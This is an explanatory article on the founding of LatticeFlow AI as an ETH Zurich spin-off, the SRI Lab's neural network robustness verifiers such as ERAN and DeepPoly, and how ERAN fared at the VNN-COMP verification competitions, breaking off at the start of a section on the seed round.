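# The founding of LatticeFlow AI as an ETH Zurich spin-off

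## Who founded LatticeFlow, and how is it tied to the SRI Lab?

LatticeFlow AI is a Zurich company that assesses AI systems for the organisations that build or use them. Petar Tsankov, Pavol Bielik, Martin Vechev and Andreas Krause, computer scientists from ETH Zurich (the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology), founded it in 2020 as LatticeFlow. Tsankov became chief executive and Bielik chief technology officer, while Vechev and Krause remained professors. On its website, the company now presents a platform that links AI governance (an organisation's rules and controls for its AI) with technical checks of the AI systems. The founders say there that their original goal was a platform for building AI models that work reliably outside the laboratory.

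Vechev heads the Secure, Reliable and Intelligent Systems Lab, or SRI Lab, in ETH Zurich's computer science department. Tsankov was a senior researcher in the lab, and Bielik earned a doctorate there. Three of the four founders therefore came from the SRI Lab, while the fourth, Krause, led a different group.

### Stop signs, robustness and certification

When ETH Zurich (2021) announced the company's first funding, its example of an unreliable model was a driver assistance system that misreads a stop sign, perhaps because the sun is shining on the camera. An attacker can also cause such an error deliberately. Starting with a photograph of a stop sign that a neural network classifies correctly, the attacker changes the brightness of its pixels by amounts too small to notice until the network classifies it as a speed limit sign. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example. The network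 is robust around the original photograph if its classification stays the same whenever no pixel changes by more than a set limit, ε. Testing can find adversarial examples but can hardly rule them out, because there are too many possible pictures to check. For a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, letting each pixel stay the same or move one step up or down already gives 3^10,000 pictures, a number with more than 4,700 digits. Certification is a mathematical proof that the network classifies every picture within the limit the same way. The proof holds only up to ε, and glare can change pixels by much more, so a certified network may still misread the sign in bright sun.

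Vechev defined "trustworthy" to mean that "we can mathematically ensure that an AI system does what we expect", according to Ilieva's report for the Bulgarian news agency BTA, *AI Startup Co-founded by Bulgarian Scientists Raises USD 2.8 Million*. Few commercial AI products could meet that standard as worded. It is easier to understand as an ambition, since Vechev had spent his career proving properties of software.

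### The SRI Lab

Vechev earned a doctorate at Cambridge, worked at IBM's T.J. Watson Research Center in New York and moved to ETH Zurich in 2012. His field was program analysis, which works out what a piece of software can and cannot do without running it on every possible input. The SRI Lab's news page goes back to 2012 and roughly shows how the group's interests spread. The early entries concern concurrent programs, whose computations run at the same time and can interfere with one another. Later ones cover models that learn from large collections of code, security tools for blockchains, the configuration of computer networks, and Silq, a programming language for quantum computers.

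The group started working on neural networks fairly late. Its paper on certifying the safety and robustness of deep learning was accepted at a 2018 security conference, and the lab then released ERAN, its open-source verifier for neural networks. This was a smaller step than it may look, because a trained network is also a program, and working out what it can answer for any picture within ε of a given one is a program analysis problem.

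The lab's members called the company "Our new ETH spin-off LatticeFlow" when they posted the news of its first funding. The university's announcement did not name the lab, but it cited ERAN, the work of "Professor Vechev and his team", as evidence of the founders' abilities.

### The four founders

Tsankov, the chief executive, studied at Georgia Tech before taking a doctorate at ETH Zurich. According to the SRI Lab's news page, he also received a John Atanasoff Prize, which the President of Bulgaria awards. Founder Lodge (2022), a site that tracks start-up funding, reproduced a first-person profile in which Tsankov lists five systems he helped to create: ERAN; VerX and Securify, which check smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain and often control money); DeGuard, which makes deliberately obscured Android apps readable again; and SyNET, which generates configurations for computer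 networks. The site is a thin source, but the SRI Lab announced all of these except SyNET as its own releases. Judging by that list, Tsankov came to AI from security and program analysis, since only ERAN deals with neural networks.

Bielik, the chief technology officer, was one of Vechev's doctoral students. Bielik appears on the lab's news page years before the company existed, first for a talk at the software conference Strange Loop and later for winning a Facebook PhD fellowship. Bielik researched machine learning for code, in which models trained on many existing programs help to write or analyse new ones.

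Vechev took no executive post. He was already well known in programming languages and had received the Robin Milner Young Researcher Award in 2019 from ACM SIGPLAN, the field's main professional body.

Krause is the founder from outside the lab. He led the Learning and Adaptive Systems group, which studies machine learning, and was a founding co-director of the Swiss Data Science Center. According to the company's press release, published by Startupticker.ch, Krause and ETH Zurich founded the ETH AI Center in October 2020, with trustworthy AI as a core topic. In its announcement, ETH Zurich said both professors researched trustworthy AI at that centre. But the company was already some months old when the centre opened, so it cannot have begun there.

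Krause had also worked with Vechev's group before. He, Vechev and Vechev's doctoral student Veselin Raychev wrote a paper, published in 2015, on predicting the properties of programs from large bodies of existing code. It described JSNice, one of the lab's early tools. The collaboration was therefore at least five years old when LatticeFlow was founded, and it combined Vechev's work in program analysis with Krause's in machine learning. The founders similarly describe their expertise as formal methods, symbolic reasoning and machine learning.

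Most accounts of who founded the company come from people close to it. INSAIT's *LatticeFlow* lists the same four names and the same two executives, but INSAIT is a research institute in Sofia that Vechev founded. The commercial register is better evidence. OnlineInfo.ch's *LatticeFlow AG* (2026), an unofficial copy of the register data, lists Tsankov and Bielik as current board members and the two professors, Vechev and Krause, as former ones, so all four have held formal positions in the company. The company's website still lists Krause as a scientific advisor and gives Vechev no title beyond co-founder.

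### DeepCode and ChainSecurity

Vechev and Tsankov had previously co-founded ChainSecurity, another ETH spin-off, which audited smart contracts. The SRI Lab credits it with preventing a serious security problem in a planned upgrade of the Ethereum blockchain. PwC Switzerland took over ChainSecurity in January 2020. Vechev had also co-founded DeepCode, whose software used machine learning to review code, and the security company Snyk bought it in September 2020. LatticeFlow was founded between the two sales.

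TechCrunch's January 2021 report on LatticeFlow's funding credits DeepCode to Tsankov, almost certainly by mistake. LatticeFlow's own press release, as Startupticker.ch carried it, names Vechev as a co-founder of DeepCode, and Vechev and Tsankov together as co-founders of ChainSecurity. Ilieva, who spoke to Vechev, gives the same account. Tsankov's own profile on Founder Lodge mentions ChainSecurity and its sale but not DeepCode, which would be an odd omission if he had founded it, since Snyk bought the company.

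LatticeFlow also seems to fit a pattern of companies building on research by Vechev's group. The group had built Securify and VerX for smart contracts, and ChainSecurity sold smart contract audits. The group had also worked for years on learning from code, and DeepCode sold code review. LatticeFlow's subject was neural networks. Vechev has since co-founded NetFabric, LogicStar and Invariant Labs, the last of which Snyk bought in 2025.

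### What "ETH spin-off" means

The term is a label whose name and logo ETH Zurich protects, and the university's guidelines set out which companies may use them, according to DUZ (2023), a German magazine on higher education. The fullest outside description of the procedure is in *Querschnittsprüfung der Nebenbeschäftigungen mit Schwerpunkt Interessenkonflikte* (2023), an audit by the Swiss Federal Audit Office (EFK) of side jobs and conflicts of interest at the country's federal technical universities and research institutes.

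Founders apply to ETH transfer, the university's technology transfer office, which recognises the company as a spin-off if it meets the conditions in the guidelines. A recognised company can use the spin-off label and receives some defined benefits, such as cheaper rooms. Founders who want to keep a job at the university need permission for the second occupation and may have to reduce their hours. If the company uses patents, software or other protected property of ETH Zurich, it negotiates a licence with the university. The university can also take a stake in the company under a further contract.

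A university release, *ETH Zurich sees record number of new companies* (2026), describes the spin-off label as one for companies whose business is based on ETH research findings. The auditors at the EFK noted that some spin-offs use no protected ETH property and so need no licence. LatticeFlow's spin-off status is good evidence that the company drew on research at the university, but it doesn't show whether the company licensed any ETH software or whether ETH Zurich owns part of it. The phrase "Backed by ETH Zurich" on the company's website doesn't settle either question.

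The spin-off label is also not especially rare. The EFK counted 141 new ETH Zurich spin-offs from 2017 to June 2022, between 25 and 34 a year.

Under the rules, a single professor may hold at most 20 per cent of a spin-off, and several professors together at most 30 per cent. The auditors thought such limits sensible because a large stake can compromise a professor's independence, and a professor who keeps too much influence for too long can hinder a young company. If the version they examined already applied in 2020, Vechev and Krause, the two professors among LatticeFlow's founders, could have owned no more than 30 per cent between them. Neither the university's announcement nor the company's press release gave the founders' shares.

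### The date of founding

The best-supported founding date for LatticeFlow is July 2020. On 20 January 2021, ETH Zurich wrote that the company had received its funding six months after its foundation, and the press release on Startupticker.ch counts the same six months from incorporation. Two directory entries also give July 2020, startup.ch's *LatticeFlow AG* for the foundation and TOP 100 Swiss Startup Award's *Top 100 2025* (2025) for the incorporation. These four sources are not all independent, because the university drew on the company's press release and the two directory entries describe the company in almost the same words. Still, nothing contradicts them, and Switzerland Global Enterprise, the country's export and investment promotion agency, also puts the founding in 2020.

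The exact founding day would have to come from the commercial register, but the copy at OnlineInfo.ch has no date of entry. It lists the company as LatticeFlow AG, a joint-stock company with the number CHE-446.584.588. The registered purpose is to develop and sell software and provide related services, with no mention of AI. The verification competition in which ERAN took part was also held in July 2020, and the founders cited ERAN's result in their press release half a year later.

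## What research did the company grow out of?

LatticeFlow grew mainly out of a line of neural network verifiers that the SRI Lab published from 2018 onwards. A verifier takes a trained network and one input, and tries to prove that no small change to the input alters the network's answer. Vechev co-wrote every paper in that line, and Tsankov co-wrote the first. Bielik and Krause had studied other reliability problems, in models of code and in learning from faulty examples.

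### Local robustness

An image classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. Let x be the input, a list of pixel values, and let c be the class that the network picks for x. Write f_k(x) for the score of class k. The network is locally robust at x, with perturbation radius ε, if

f_c(x′) > f_k(x′) for every class k other than c and every x′ with |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε for all i.

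Each pixel may move by up to ε in either direction, independently of the others, and c must still win.

As with the stop sign, there are far too many x′ to test one by one. In *AI2*, the 2018 paper on the lab's first verifier of this kind, Gehr, Mirman and colleagues counted more than 10^1154 ways to brighten just the 84 bright pixels in a picture of a handwritten 8.

### Abstract interpretation

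Abstract interpretation avoids the counting problem by computing with whole sets of inputs. Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced it in the 1970s to analyse ordinary programs.

The verifier first encloses all the allowed inputs in a simple shape that a few numbers can describe. The simplest is a box, which has one interval for each pixel. The verifier then passes the shape through the network layer by layer, using a rule for each layer that turns a shape containing every value that can enter the layer into one containing every value that can leave it. If class c scores highest at every point in the final shape, the network is robust, because that shape contains every output the allowed inputs can produce.

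A typical layer computes weighted sums and then applies ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The verifier can compute the effect of weighted sums on some shapes exactly, but ReLU bends them, and the result usually no longer belongs to the family of shapes that the verifier can handle. The verifier must then replace it with a somewhat larger shape from that family. The method is still sound, meaning that it never declares a false property proved, but it isn't complete. If another class scores higher than c somewhere in the output shape, the verifier can't determine whether the network can produce that output or whether the enlargement added it.

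### A worked example

Take a network with two inputs, x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.25, and two scores:

A = ReLU(x1 + x2) and B = ReLU(x1 − x2).

Here A is 0.85 and B is 0.35, so the network picks class A. With ε = 0.2, x1 can lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8 and x2 anywhere from 0.05 to 0.45. The network picks A for all of these inputs only if A − B stays above zero.

With intervals, A ranges from 0.45 to 1.25. The input to the second ReLU, z = x1 − x2, ranges from −0.05 to 0.75, so B ranges from 0 to 0.75. The lowest A minus the highest B is 0.45 − 0.75 = −0.30, so the proof fails. No input produces that result, because A is lowest when x1 is 0.4 and B is highest when x1 is 0.8. The interval calculation ignores that both scores depend on the same x1.

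DeepPoly, a verifier that the lab published in 2019, keeps that connection. When the input z of a ReLU ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, DeepPoly bounds the output from above by a straight line:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph and never dips below it. With l = −0.05 and u = 0.75 it gives B ≤ 0.9375(z + 0.05). DeepPoly then replaces z by x1 − x2, a step called back-substitution, and obtains

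A − B ≥ 0.0625·x1 + 1.9375·x2 − 0.046875.

The right-hand side is smallest when both inputs are smallest, at x1 = 0.4 and x2 = 0.05, where it equals 0.075. That is above zero, so the network is robust for this input and this ε. The true minimum of A − B is 0.10, so the straight line made the bound only 0.025 too low.

DeepPoly is incomplete, so it can fail to prove that a robust network is robust. At a slightly larger ε of 0.23, the network is still robust because the true minimum is positive, at 0.04, but DeepPoly cannot prove it because its lower bound drops to −0.015.

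### AI2

Gehr and colleagues presented AI2 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2018. AI2 mainly used zonotopes, symmetric many-sided solids that, unlike boxes, can represent the fact that two values depend on the same pixel. To apply a ReLU to a zonotope, AI2 split it where the input changes sign, processed each half separately and enclosed the results in a new zonotope.

The experiments used ten pictures from each of two standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits in greyscale) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The allowed changes were narrower than in the definition above, since only pixels within δ of full brightness could change, and they could only get brighter. Testing each picture with six values of δ, from 0.001 to 0.085, made 60 questions for each collection.

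On convolutional networks, the usual type for images, AI2 proved every case at the smallest δ and fewer as δ grew. For the digits, it proved no cases using boxes once δ reached 0.025, but using zonotopes it still proved 80 per cent at both 0.025 and 0.045. AI2 took up to an hour on the network for colour photographs, which had about 53,000 neurons.

The leading alternative was Reluplex, which is complete, meaning that it settles every case given enough time. It couldn't handle convolutional networks, so Gehr and colleagues compared the two tools on simpler networks, with a limit of one hour per case. On a network with six layers of 200 neurons, the most precise AI2 setting tested proved 57 of the 60 cases, while Reluplex proved 3. With nine layers, AI2 proved 45 and Reluplex none. However, Reluplex found counterexamples for some of the nine-layer cases, and AI2 did not look for counterexamples.

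Ten pictures per collection is a small sample, and brightening is a mild change, but AI2 showed that abstract interpretation works on networks far beyond the reach of the exact methods of the time. Gehr and colleagues also used AI2 to compare ways of hardening a network against one well-known attack. Over 20 trials, the distance AI2 could prove safe in the direction of the attack averaged 0.026 for an ordinary network and 0.209 for the best hardened one.

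### DeepZ and DeepPoly

AI2's cutting and rejoining was slow and lost precision at every ReLU. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (NeurIPS 2018), by Singh, Gehr and colleagues, kept the zonotopes but replaced that step. Their verifier, DeepZ, encloses the graph of each ReLU between two parallel lines. The upper one is the line in the worked example, so DeepZ would have proved that example too.

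DeepZ's best-known result concerns an MNIST network with 88,500 hidden units. DeepZ verified 97 per cent of the cases at ε = 0.1, taking 133 seconds on average. This ε allows every pixel to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 of the usual 255 brightness steps. But Singh and colleagues had made the network unusually easy to verify by training it with DiffAI, another SRI Lab method, which uses abstract interpretation during training. Colour photographs were much harder to verify. On a DiffAI-trained network for CIFAR-10, DeepZ verified half of the cases at ε = 0.006, or about one and a half brightness steps.

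In January 2019, *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly, which dropped the requirement that the two lines be parallel. It kept the same upper line. Its lower line is either zero or z itself, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lines. In the worked example, that area is 0.02, compared with 0.0375 for DeepZ. DeepPoly keeps only one lower line per neuron because, with two, the number of combinations can double with each additional term in a sum.

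The SRI Lab has published a comparison of the two verifiers on ConvBig, a smaller MNIST network that it also trained with DiffAI:

| ε | DeepZ: verified share (average time) | DeepPoly: verified share (average time) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97% (5 s) | 97% (50 s) |
| 0.2 | 79% (7 s) | 78% (61 s) |
| 0.3 | 37% (17 s) | 43% (88 s) |

DeepPoly was slower throughout and clearly ahead only at the largest ε. A wider range contains more real adversarial examples and leaves more ReLUs with inputs on both sides of zero, where the verifier has to approximate. Either or both could explain the fall from 97 per cent, but the table doesn't separate their effects.

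Other results suggest that the particular network matters as much as the verifier. Singh's slides for a talk, *Safe and Robust Deep Learning*, list 93 per cent for DeepPoly at ε = 0.3 on a network with the same name, size and kind of training, presumably a different trained copy. Verifiers leave many cases undecided on networks without such training. The SRI Lab reports that one such network classified 947 of 1,000 digits correctly, of which at most 820 could be robust at ε = 0.026. PRIMA, a later and more precise method from the lab, proved 428 of them robust.

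### ERAN and its date

ERAN is the open-source program that gathers these methods, including DeepZ, DeepPoly and several refinements. The SRI Lab asks researchers to compare their tools with ERAN instead of AI2, because ERAN covers what AI2 did. For each picture, it reports a proof, a counterexample or a failure to decide. It can also pass hard cases to an exact solver, which makes it complete but slower. ERAN's Apache licence allows commercial use, so LatticeFlow could have used the code without a special agreement with the university.

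The company dates ERAN earlier than the lab's news list suggests. According to Startupticker's *LatticeFlow raises $2.8M to enable reliable and trustworthy AI*, which reproduces the 2021 press release, Vechev and his team introduced ERAN in 2017 and could then, for the first time, verify large models "with millions of parameters". The SRI Lab's news list has no dates but runs from newest to oldest. It places ERAN's release shortly after the acceptance of two papers for NIPS 2018 (now NeurIPS), which points to late 2018. AI2, ERAN's forerunner, also appeared in 2018.

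The network sizes support the same conclusion. Judging by the layers that the two papers describe, AI2's networks all had fewer than a million parameters, while DeepZ's largest had about 11 million. The claim about millions of parameters is therefore true of the lab's work in late 2018 but not of AI2. The research may have begun in 2017, since a paper for a 2018 conference takes some months to prepare, but 2017 is about a year too early for ERAN.

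### What a robustness proof leaves out

Each DeepPoly proof covers only one picture and its near copies, so the verifier has to be run again for each new picture. *Testing artificial intelligence*, an article in the Swiss research magazine Horizons, therefore overstated the method's abilities when it introduced DeepPoly as a test that could automatically ensure the reliability of AI algorithms.

Many everyday changes are also too large for any useful ε. According to ETH Zurich's announcement, a driver assistance system might misread a stop sign because of glare or because the sign stands together with other signs. An extra sign replaces a whole block of pixels, and snow or an unfamiliar street changes most of the picture. A driver still sees a stop sign, but the new picture is far from the old one when they are compared pixel by pixel.

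Bad labels are a separate problem, because the definition of local robustness compares the network's answer for x′ only with its answer for x, not with the true answer. If people labelled a type of sign wrongly in the training data, the network can be provably robust and still wrong. ERAN skips test pictures that the network misclassifies, but it finds them using the test labels, which may contain the same mistake.

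### Rotations and other geometric changes

The lab also tried to get beyond small changes in brightness. Rotating a white digit on a black background by a few degrees turns some pixels along its edges from black to white, a change of 1 on a scale where ε was 0.1. A box with a radius of 1 contains every possible picture, so it is useless for a proof. But a rotation depends on only one number, the angle, and a verifier can use that.

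In 2018 Gehr and colleagues were building a library for rotations, smoothing and similar changes. Singh and colleagues then published the DeepPoly paper, with what they believed were the first robustness proofs for rotations. They divided the range of angles into small pieces, enclosed the images each piece could produce, and ran DeepPoly on every piece. If every piece passes, the network is robust across the whole range.

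DeepG, another SRI Lab tool from 2019, made the enclosures tighter. As *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) explains, DeepG takes a range of geometric settings, computes a region that contains all the resulting pictures, and passes it to DeepPoly. To find that region, it samples some settings and uses a limit on how fast the pixels can change between them. In his slides, Singh reports a success rate of 86 per cent for rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, on an MNIST network with 4,804 neurons.

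By 2020 the lab could prove robustness against sizeable rotations, though the images were small pictures of digits. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) called the existing geometric verifiers "exceedingly slow" and built one that was between 60 and 42,600 times faster. They used it for the first verification of geometric robustness in a self-driving task. Two of the four authors, Singh and Sasa Misailovic, had earlier worked in Vechev's lab.

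Industry is still working on the problem. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, presented Super-DeepG, a faster and more precise successor to DeepG. Super-DeepG handles rotation, scaling, shearing and translation. Glare and new surroundings are harder to treat this way, because a few numbers describe them less neatly than an angle describes a rotation.

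### The founders' own papers

The SRI Lab lists eight papers behind ERAN, not counting AI2. Vechev co-wrote all eight, without any of the other three founders. Tsankov's claim to have helped create ERAN therefore rests mainly on AI2. Singh, the first author of the DeepZ and DeepPoly papers, moved to the University of Illinois and did not co-found LatticeFlow.

Bielik's work extended adversarial examples to code. In *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, Bielik and Vechev (2020) studied networks that predict the types in JavaScript and TypeScript programs, such as whether a variable holds a number or text. In their example, renaming a variable from "hex" to "color" doesn't change what the program does, but the network then predicts the wrong types for the variable and for a function that uses it.

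Bielik and Vechev tested five kinds of network, which predicted between 83 and 89 per cent of types correctly, but for about half of all the cases some harmless edit led to a wrong answer. The standard remedy, training on adversarial examples, added at most 7 percentage points of robustness. In addition to this training, they let the network decline to answer when it was unsure and removed the parts of a program that had no bearing on the prediction. Together, these measures raised one network's robustness from 52.1 to 67.0 per cent, with an accuracy of 87.7 per cent.

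Bielik and Vechev got those robustness figures by attacking the models with up to 1,300 rounds of edits, not by proving them robust, so the true share may be lower. They described verifying realistic networks for code as an open problem. They also trained models to answer only when almost certain to be right. The few remaining mistakes involved code structures missing from the training data, and they concluded that the data must be diverse enough to include such cases.

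Krause's contribution came from machine learning, and part of it concerned errors in the data. *Learning programs from noisy data* (Raychev, Bielik and colleagues, 2016), which Vechev and Krause co-wrote, described how to learn a program from examples when some of them are wrong. The method alternates between two components. One proposes a program that fits a small sample, with a safeguard against fitting it too closely. The other checks how well that program does on the data and uses the result to choose the next sample. One of the tools the researchers built this way could identify the incorrect examples, a kind of fault that a robustness proof does not detect. Three of LatticeFlow's four founders had worked together on faulty data four years before they started the company.

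## Did ERAN win the 2020 verification competition?

ERAN did not officially win, because the 2020 competition had no ranking or winner. One of ERAN's authors says it verified the most benchmarks. This may well be true, but the teams ran their tools on very different machines. The event was the first International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP. It has ranked its entrants since 2021, and the SRI Lab's tools finished near the top in the first two ranked years.

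### What the university and the company claimed

In January 2021, ETH Zurich wrote that ERAN had "won a competition" on certifying the safety of AI the year before. It listed MIT, Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (UIUC) among the teams ERAN beat. The company's own press release, which Startupticker.ch carried, made the slightly more careful claim that ERAN had "achieved the highest score" at VNN-COMP in July 2020. Since the university drew on that release, it was probably repeating the same claim, with "the highest score" reworded as a win.

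It is odd to see UIUC named among the losers, because the organisers list ERAN as a joint entry from ETH Zurich and UIUC, and none of the other seven tools came from UIUC. A team with a member at UIUC had planned to enter a tool called CROWN-IBP, but the organisers do not list it as a participant.

According to TechCrunch's report on the funding, Vechev said the founders had already been planning a company and took ERAN's result as confirmation. The dates fit this account. The organisers presented the results on 21 July 2020, and LatticeFlow dates its founding to the same month. Teams had to finish their runs by the end of June, so the founders could have known how ERAN had done a few weeks earlier, but that still leaves little time to conceive and incorporate a company.

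### What the organisers said

Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt University and Changliu Liu of Carnegie Mellon University chaired the competition. The *VNN-COMP 2020 Call for Participation* (Johnson, February 2020) described it as friendly "in the sense that there are no rankings in this iteration". The field was young, and the organisers mainly wanted researchers to share test problems, agree on file formats and learn which methods suited which problems.

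SAIL, a research group at Imperial College London that entered the tools Venus and VeriNet, wrote afterwards that the organisers had not ranked the tools. The group added that both of its tools were among the best performers on several benchmarks.

The organisers repeated the point in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023), which calls the 2020 event a "friendly competition" with "no winner". Mark Müller, the second author, was a member of the SRI Lab, so this is not a rival's attempt to play down ERAN's result.

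The only thing ERAN could still have won was a "best competition results" award. Johnson wrote in his call that there might be one if a sponsor could be found, with the community helping to choose the recipient. The organisers probably never gave it. The programme of VNN, the workshop that hosted the competition, set aside 25 minutes for the competition report and future plans and listed no award. Neither the company nor the university mentioned one, though it would have been the best support for their claim.

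The 2021 competition did give awards, and the recipients publicised them. VNN-COMP (2021) issued a certificate for the "Top Highest Score Award" to α,β-CROWN, a verifier from four American universities. The Imperial group, which had written in 2020 that nobody was ranked, announced its next result under the headline *Verinet wins the Second Highest Score Award* (SAIL, 2021).

### Why the 2020 results are hard to compare

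Each team ran its own tool on its own computers and reported the results. According to Brix and colleagues, the machines had from 4 to 40 processors and from 16 to 756 gigabytes of memory. A verifier usually has a time limit for each question, and a machine with ten times as many processors may finish a proof that a smaller one has to abandon. A tool that completed more proofs could therefore have had a better method, a bigger machine or both. The organisers concluded that the hardware differences made the reported results "incomparable".

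Many likely competitors were also missing. Bak (2020), in *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, listed 18 teams that had intended to take part before the pandemic, but eight tools eventually did. auto_LiRPA, the library on which α,β-CROWN's developers later built their verifier, was among the absentees. Even a strict ranking in 2020 would therefore have left out the group that later won the ranked competitions.

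The networks were also small. The largest had 855,600 parameters, according to Brix and colleagues, so the competition did not test the company's claim about models with millions of parameters.

### "The highest number of benchmarks"

Gagandeep Singh, first author on the DeepZ and DeepPoly papers, has made the narrower claim that ERAN verified the most benchmarks at VNN-COMP 2020. This requires only a count, not a ranking or scoring system, so it doesn't conflict with what the organisers said.

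The word "benchmark" is ambiguous here. Brix and colleagues count five benchmarks in 2020, each a set of related questions. Three used fully connected networks, two with ReLU and one with the smoother sigmoid and tanh functions, and the other two used convolutional networks. The networks classified pictures, mainly of handwritten digits, except in ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. One ACAS Xu question is whether the network will always advise a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Bak calls each of the 186 ACAS Xu questions a benchmark, and Singh presumably counted in the same way, since a total out of five would be uninformative.

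This kind of total favours tools that can attempt many kinds of question. Only one of the eight teams entered all three categories, and the average tool attempted three of the five sets. ERAN could handle all these network types, so it may have been that team. If so, it could have led the overall count while other tools did better on particular sets, which would also fit the Imperial group's account of its own results.

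In the 2025 competition, a tool called nnenum settled 1,596 questions and one called NNV settled only 1,101, but NNV finished ahead, with 796.4 points to 740.3. Neither lost points for wrong answers. Each set of questions carried the same weight regardless of size, and NNV had entered 15 sets to nnenum's 11. The company's "highest score" is therefore a stronger claim than Singh's count. Brix and colleagues describe a points system for 2021 and another for 2022, but none for 2020.

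Their review doesn't settle whether Singh's count is right, because it gives each tool's place in 2021 and 2022 but only notes which tools took part in 2020. VNN-COMP lists the original 2020 report as "Overleaf only", meaning it is on a website for writing documents jointly and was not published like the later reports. The count is plausible, given how ERAN did the following year, but it comes from one of ERAN's authors.

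### The first ranked competition

In 2021, according to the *VNN-COMP 2021 Report* (2021), twelve teams submitted tools by the end of June, and the organisers spent two weeks running them all themselves on rented Amazon computers. Each team could choose a machine with many ordinary processors or one with a graphics processor (GPU), at about the same cost.

A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a counterexample that was hard to find, 1 point for an easy counterexample, and a small bonus for being among the two fastest. It lost 100 points for a wrong answer. The organisers rescaled the points on each benchmark so that the best tool received 100, then added up the results.

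α,β-CROWN came first and VeriNet second. ERAN and OVAL, the Oxford tool, contended for third place. Which of them was ahead depended on how the organisers measured the time each tool needed to start up, and on how they decided who was right when tools disagreed. In 2021 they did that by majority vote, a strange way to settle a mathematical question, and in 2022 they replaced it. From then on, a tool that reported a counterexample had to produce it.

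One of the benchmarks that year was called "eran", presumably because the ERAN team had proposed it. α,β-CROWN won that one as well.

ERAN's third place among twelve tools is a strong result, and better evidence of its quality than anything from 2020, because the organisers ran the tools on comparable machines. But the result came in July 2021, six months after LatticeFlow announced its funding, so neither the company nor its investors could have relied on it.

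### MN-BaB and the lab's second place

The SRI Lab entered a new tool, MN-BaB, in 2022, and ERAN did not take part. MN-BaB came second of eleven, behind α,β-CROWN and ahead of VeriNet. Müller was one of the organisers that year, and the lab paid for the computers on which teams tested their tools before the final run. An automated system evaluated all the entries.

The "BaB" stands for branch and bound, which divides a problem that a verifier can't settle into smaller ones that it can. The small network from the earlier worked example shows how. DeepPoly failed on it at ε = 0.23. Branch and bound treats positive and negative values of z, the input to the second ReLU, separately:

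- If z is at least zero, B equals x1 − x2, so A − B equals 2·x2, which is never less than 0.04.
- If z is at most zero, B is zero, so A − B equals x1 + x2, which is never less than 0.39.

Class A wins in both cases, which completes the proof. But each additional ReLU can double the number of cases. Bak notes that a network with 300 neurons could in theory need 2^300 cases, so a practical tool must complete most of its proofs with few splits. MN-BaB does this by tightening its bounds with constraints that involve several neurons at once, an idea Brix and colleagues trace to ERAN's 2021 entry.

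The competition was also becoming harder. The largest network in 2022 had 138 million parameters, about 160 times as many as the largest in 2020.

### Later standings

| Year | Tools ranked | First | Second | Third | SRI Lab's tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 12 | α,β-CROWN | VeriNet | ERAN or OVAL | ERAN |
| 2022 | 11 | α,β-CROWN | MN-BaB | VeriNet | MN-BaB |
| 2025 | 7 | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | none |
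| 2026 | 13 | α,β-CROWN | vibecheck | PyRAT | none |

α,β-CROWN also won in the two years missing from the table. Its developers Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, in *Clip-and-Verify*, describe it as the winner of every competition from 2021 to 2025.

In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report a fairly clear result, with α,β-CROWN scoring 1,566.9 of a possible 1,600 points, NeuralSAT 1,430.2 and PyRAT 1,228.4. By then, tools lost 150 points for a wrong answer and earned no bonus for speed.

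α,β-CROWN won again in July 2026, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report. The runner-up, vibecheck, was new. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University had built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. ETH Zurich had no entry in either 2025 or 2026.

The approach behind ERAN has lasted better than the tool. PyRAT uses abstract interpretation with zonotopes, as AI2 did in 2018. α,β-CROWN bounds each neuron with straight lines, as DeepPoly does, though it comes from a separate series of papers that began with the CROWN method. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools have converged on this kind of calculation, run on GPUs and combined with branch and bound.

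### What LatticeFlow could fairly have claimed

In January 2021 the company could have said that ERAN took part in the first VNN-COMP and, by its authors' count, verified more benchmarks than any other tool. That claim is believable because the lab came third or fourth in 2021 and second in 2022, so it very likely had one of the leading verifiers in 2020. But these later results don't show that ERAN was better than the tools from MIT, Oxford or Imperial College in 2020, and Imperial's VeriNet finished ahead of it in the first fair comparison, in 2021.

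## What did LatticeFlow set out to do, and what did it build first?

LatticeFlow set out to help companies build AI models that work as reliably in use as they do in the laboratory. Its first product was a platform for finding and fixing errors in computer vision models, which interpret pictures, and in their training data. As the company described it, the platform searched for failures but did not prove there were none. Vechev's definition of trustworthy AI set a higher standard, under which "we can mathematically ensure" that a system does what people expect of it.

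### The plan in January 2021

In ETH Zurich's announcement of the first funding, Tsankov said the mission was to close the gap between models that do well in research settings and models that companies can trust in use. Bielik added that the work had to start with a thorough assessment of a model, during development and after deployment.

According to the press release on Startupticker.ch, the product would assess a model, identify the conditions in which it fails, help to improve it and safeguard it in use. The release doesn't explain how, but engineers can do all of this without proving anything about the model. For example, they could test a model that recognizes stop signs on many photographs, with and without reflections on the signs, and count the mistakes. After sorting the mistakes, they might find that most occur when a reflection covers some of the letters. They could then add photographs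 like these to the training data, train the model again and repeat the test. Once the model is in a car, software could watch for such reflections and warn the driver instead of relying on the model's answer.

### The seed round

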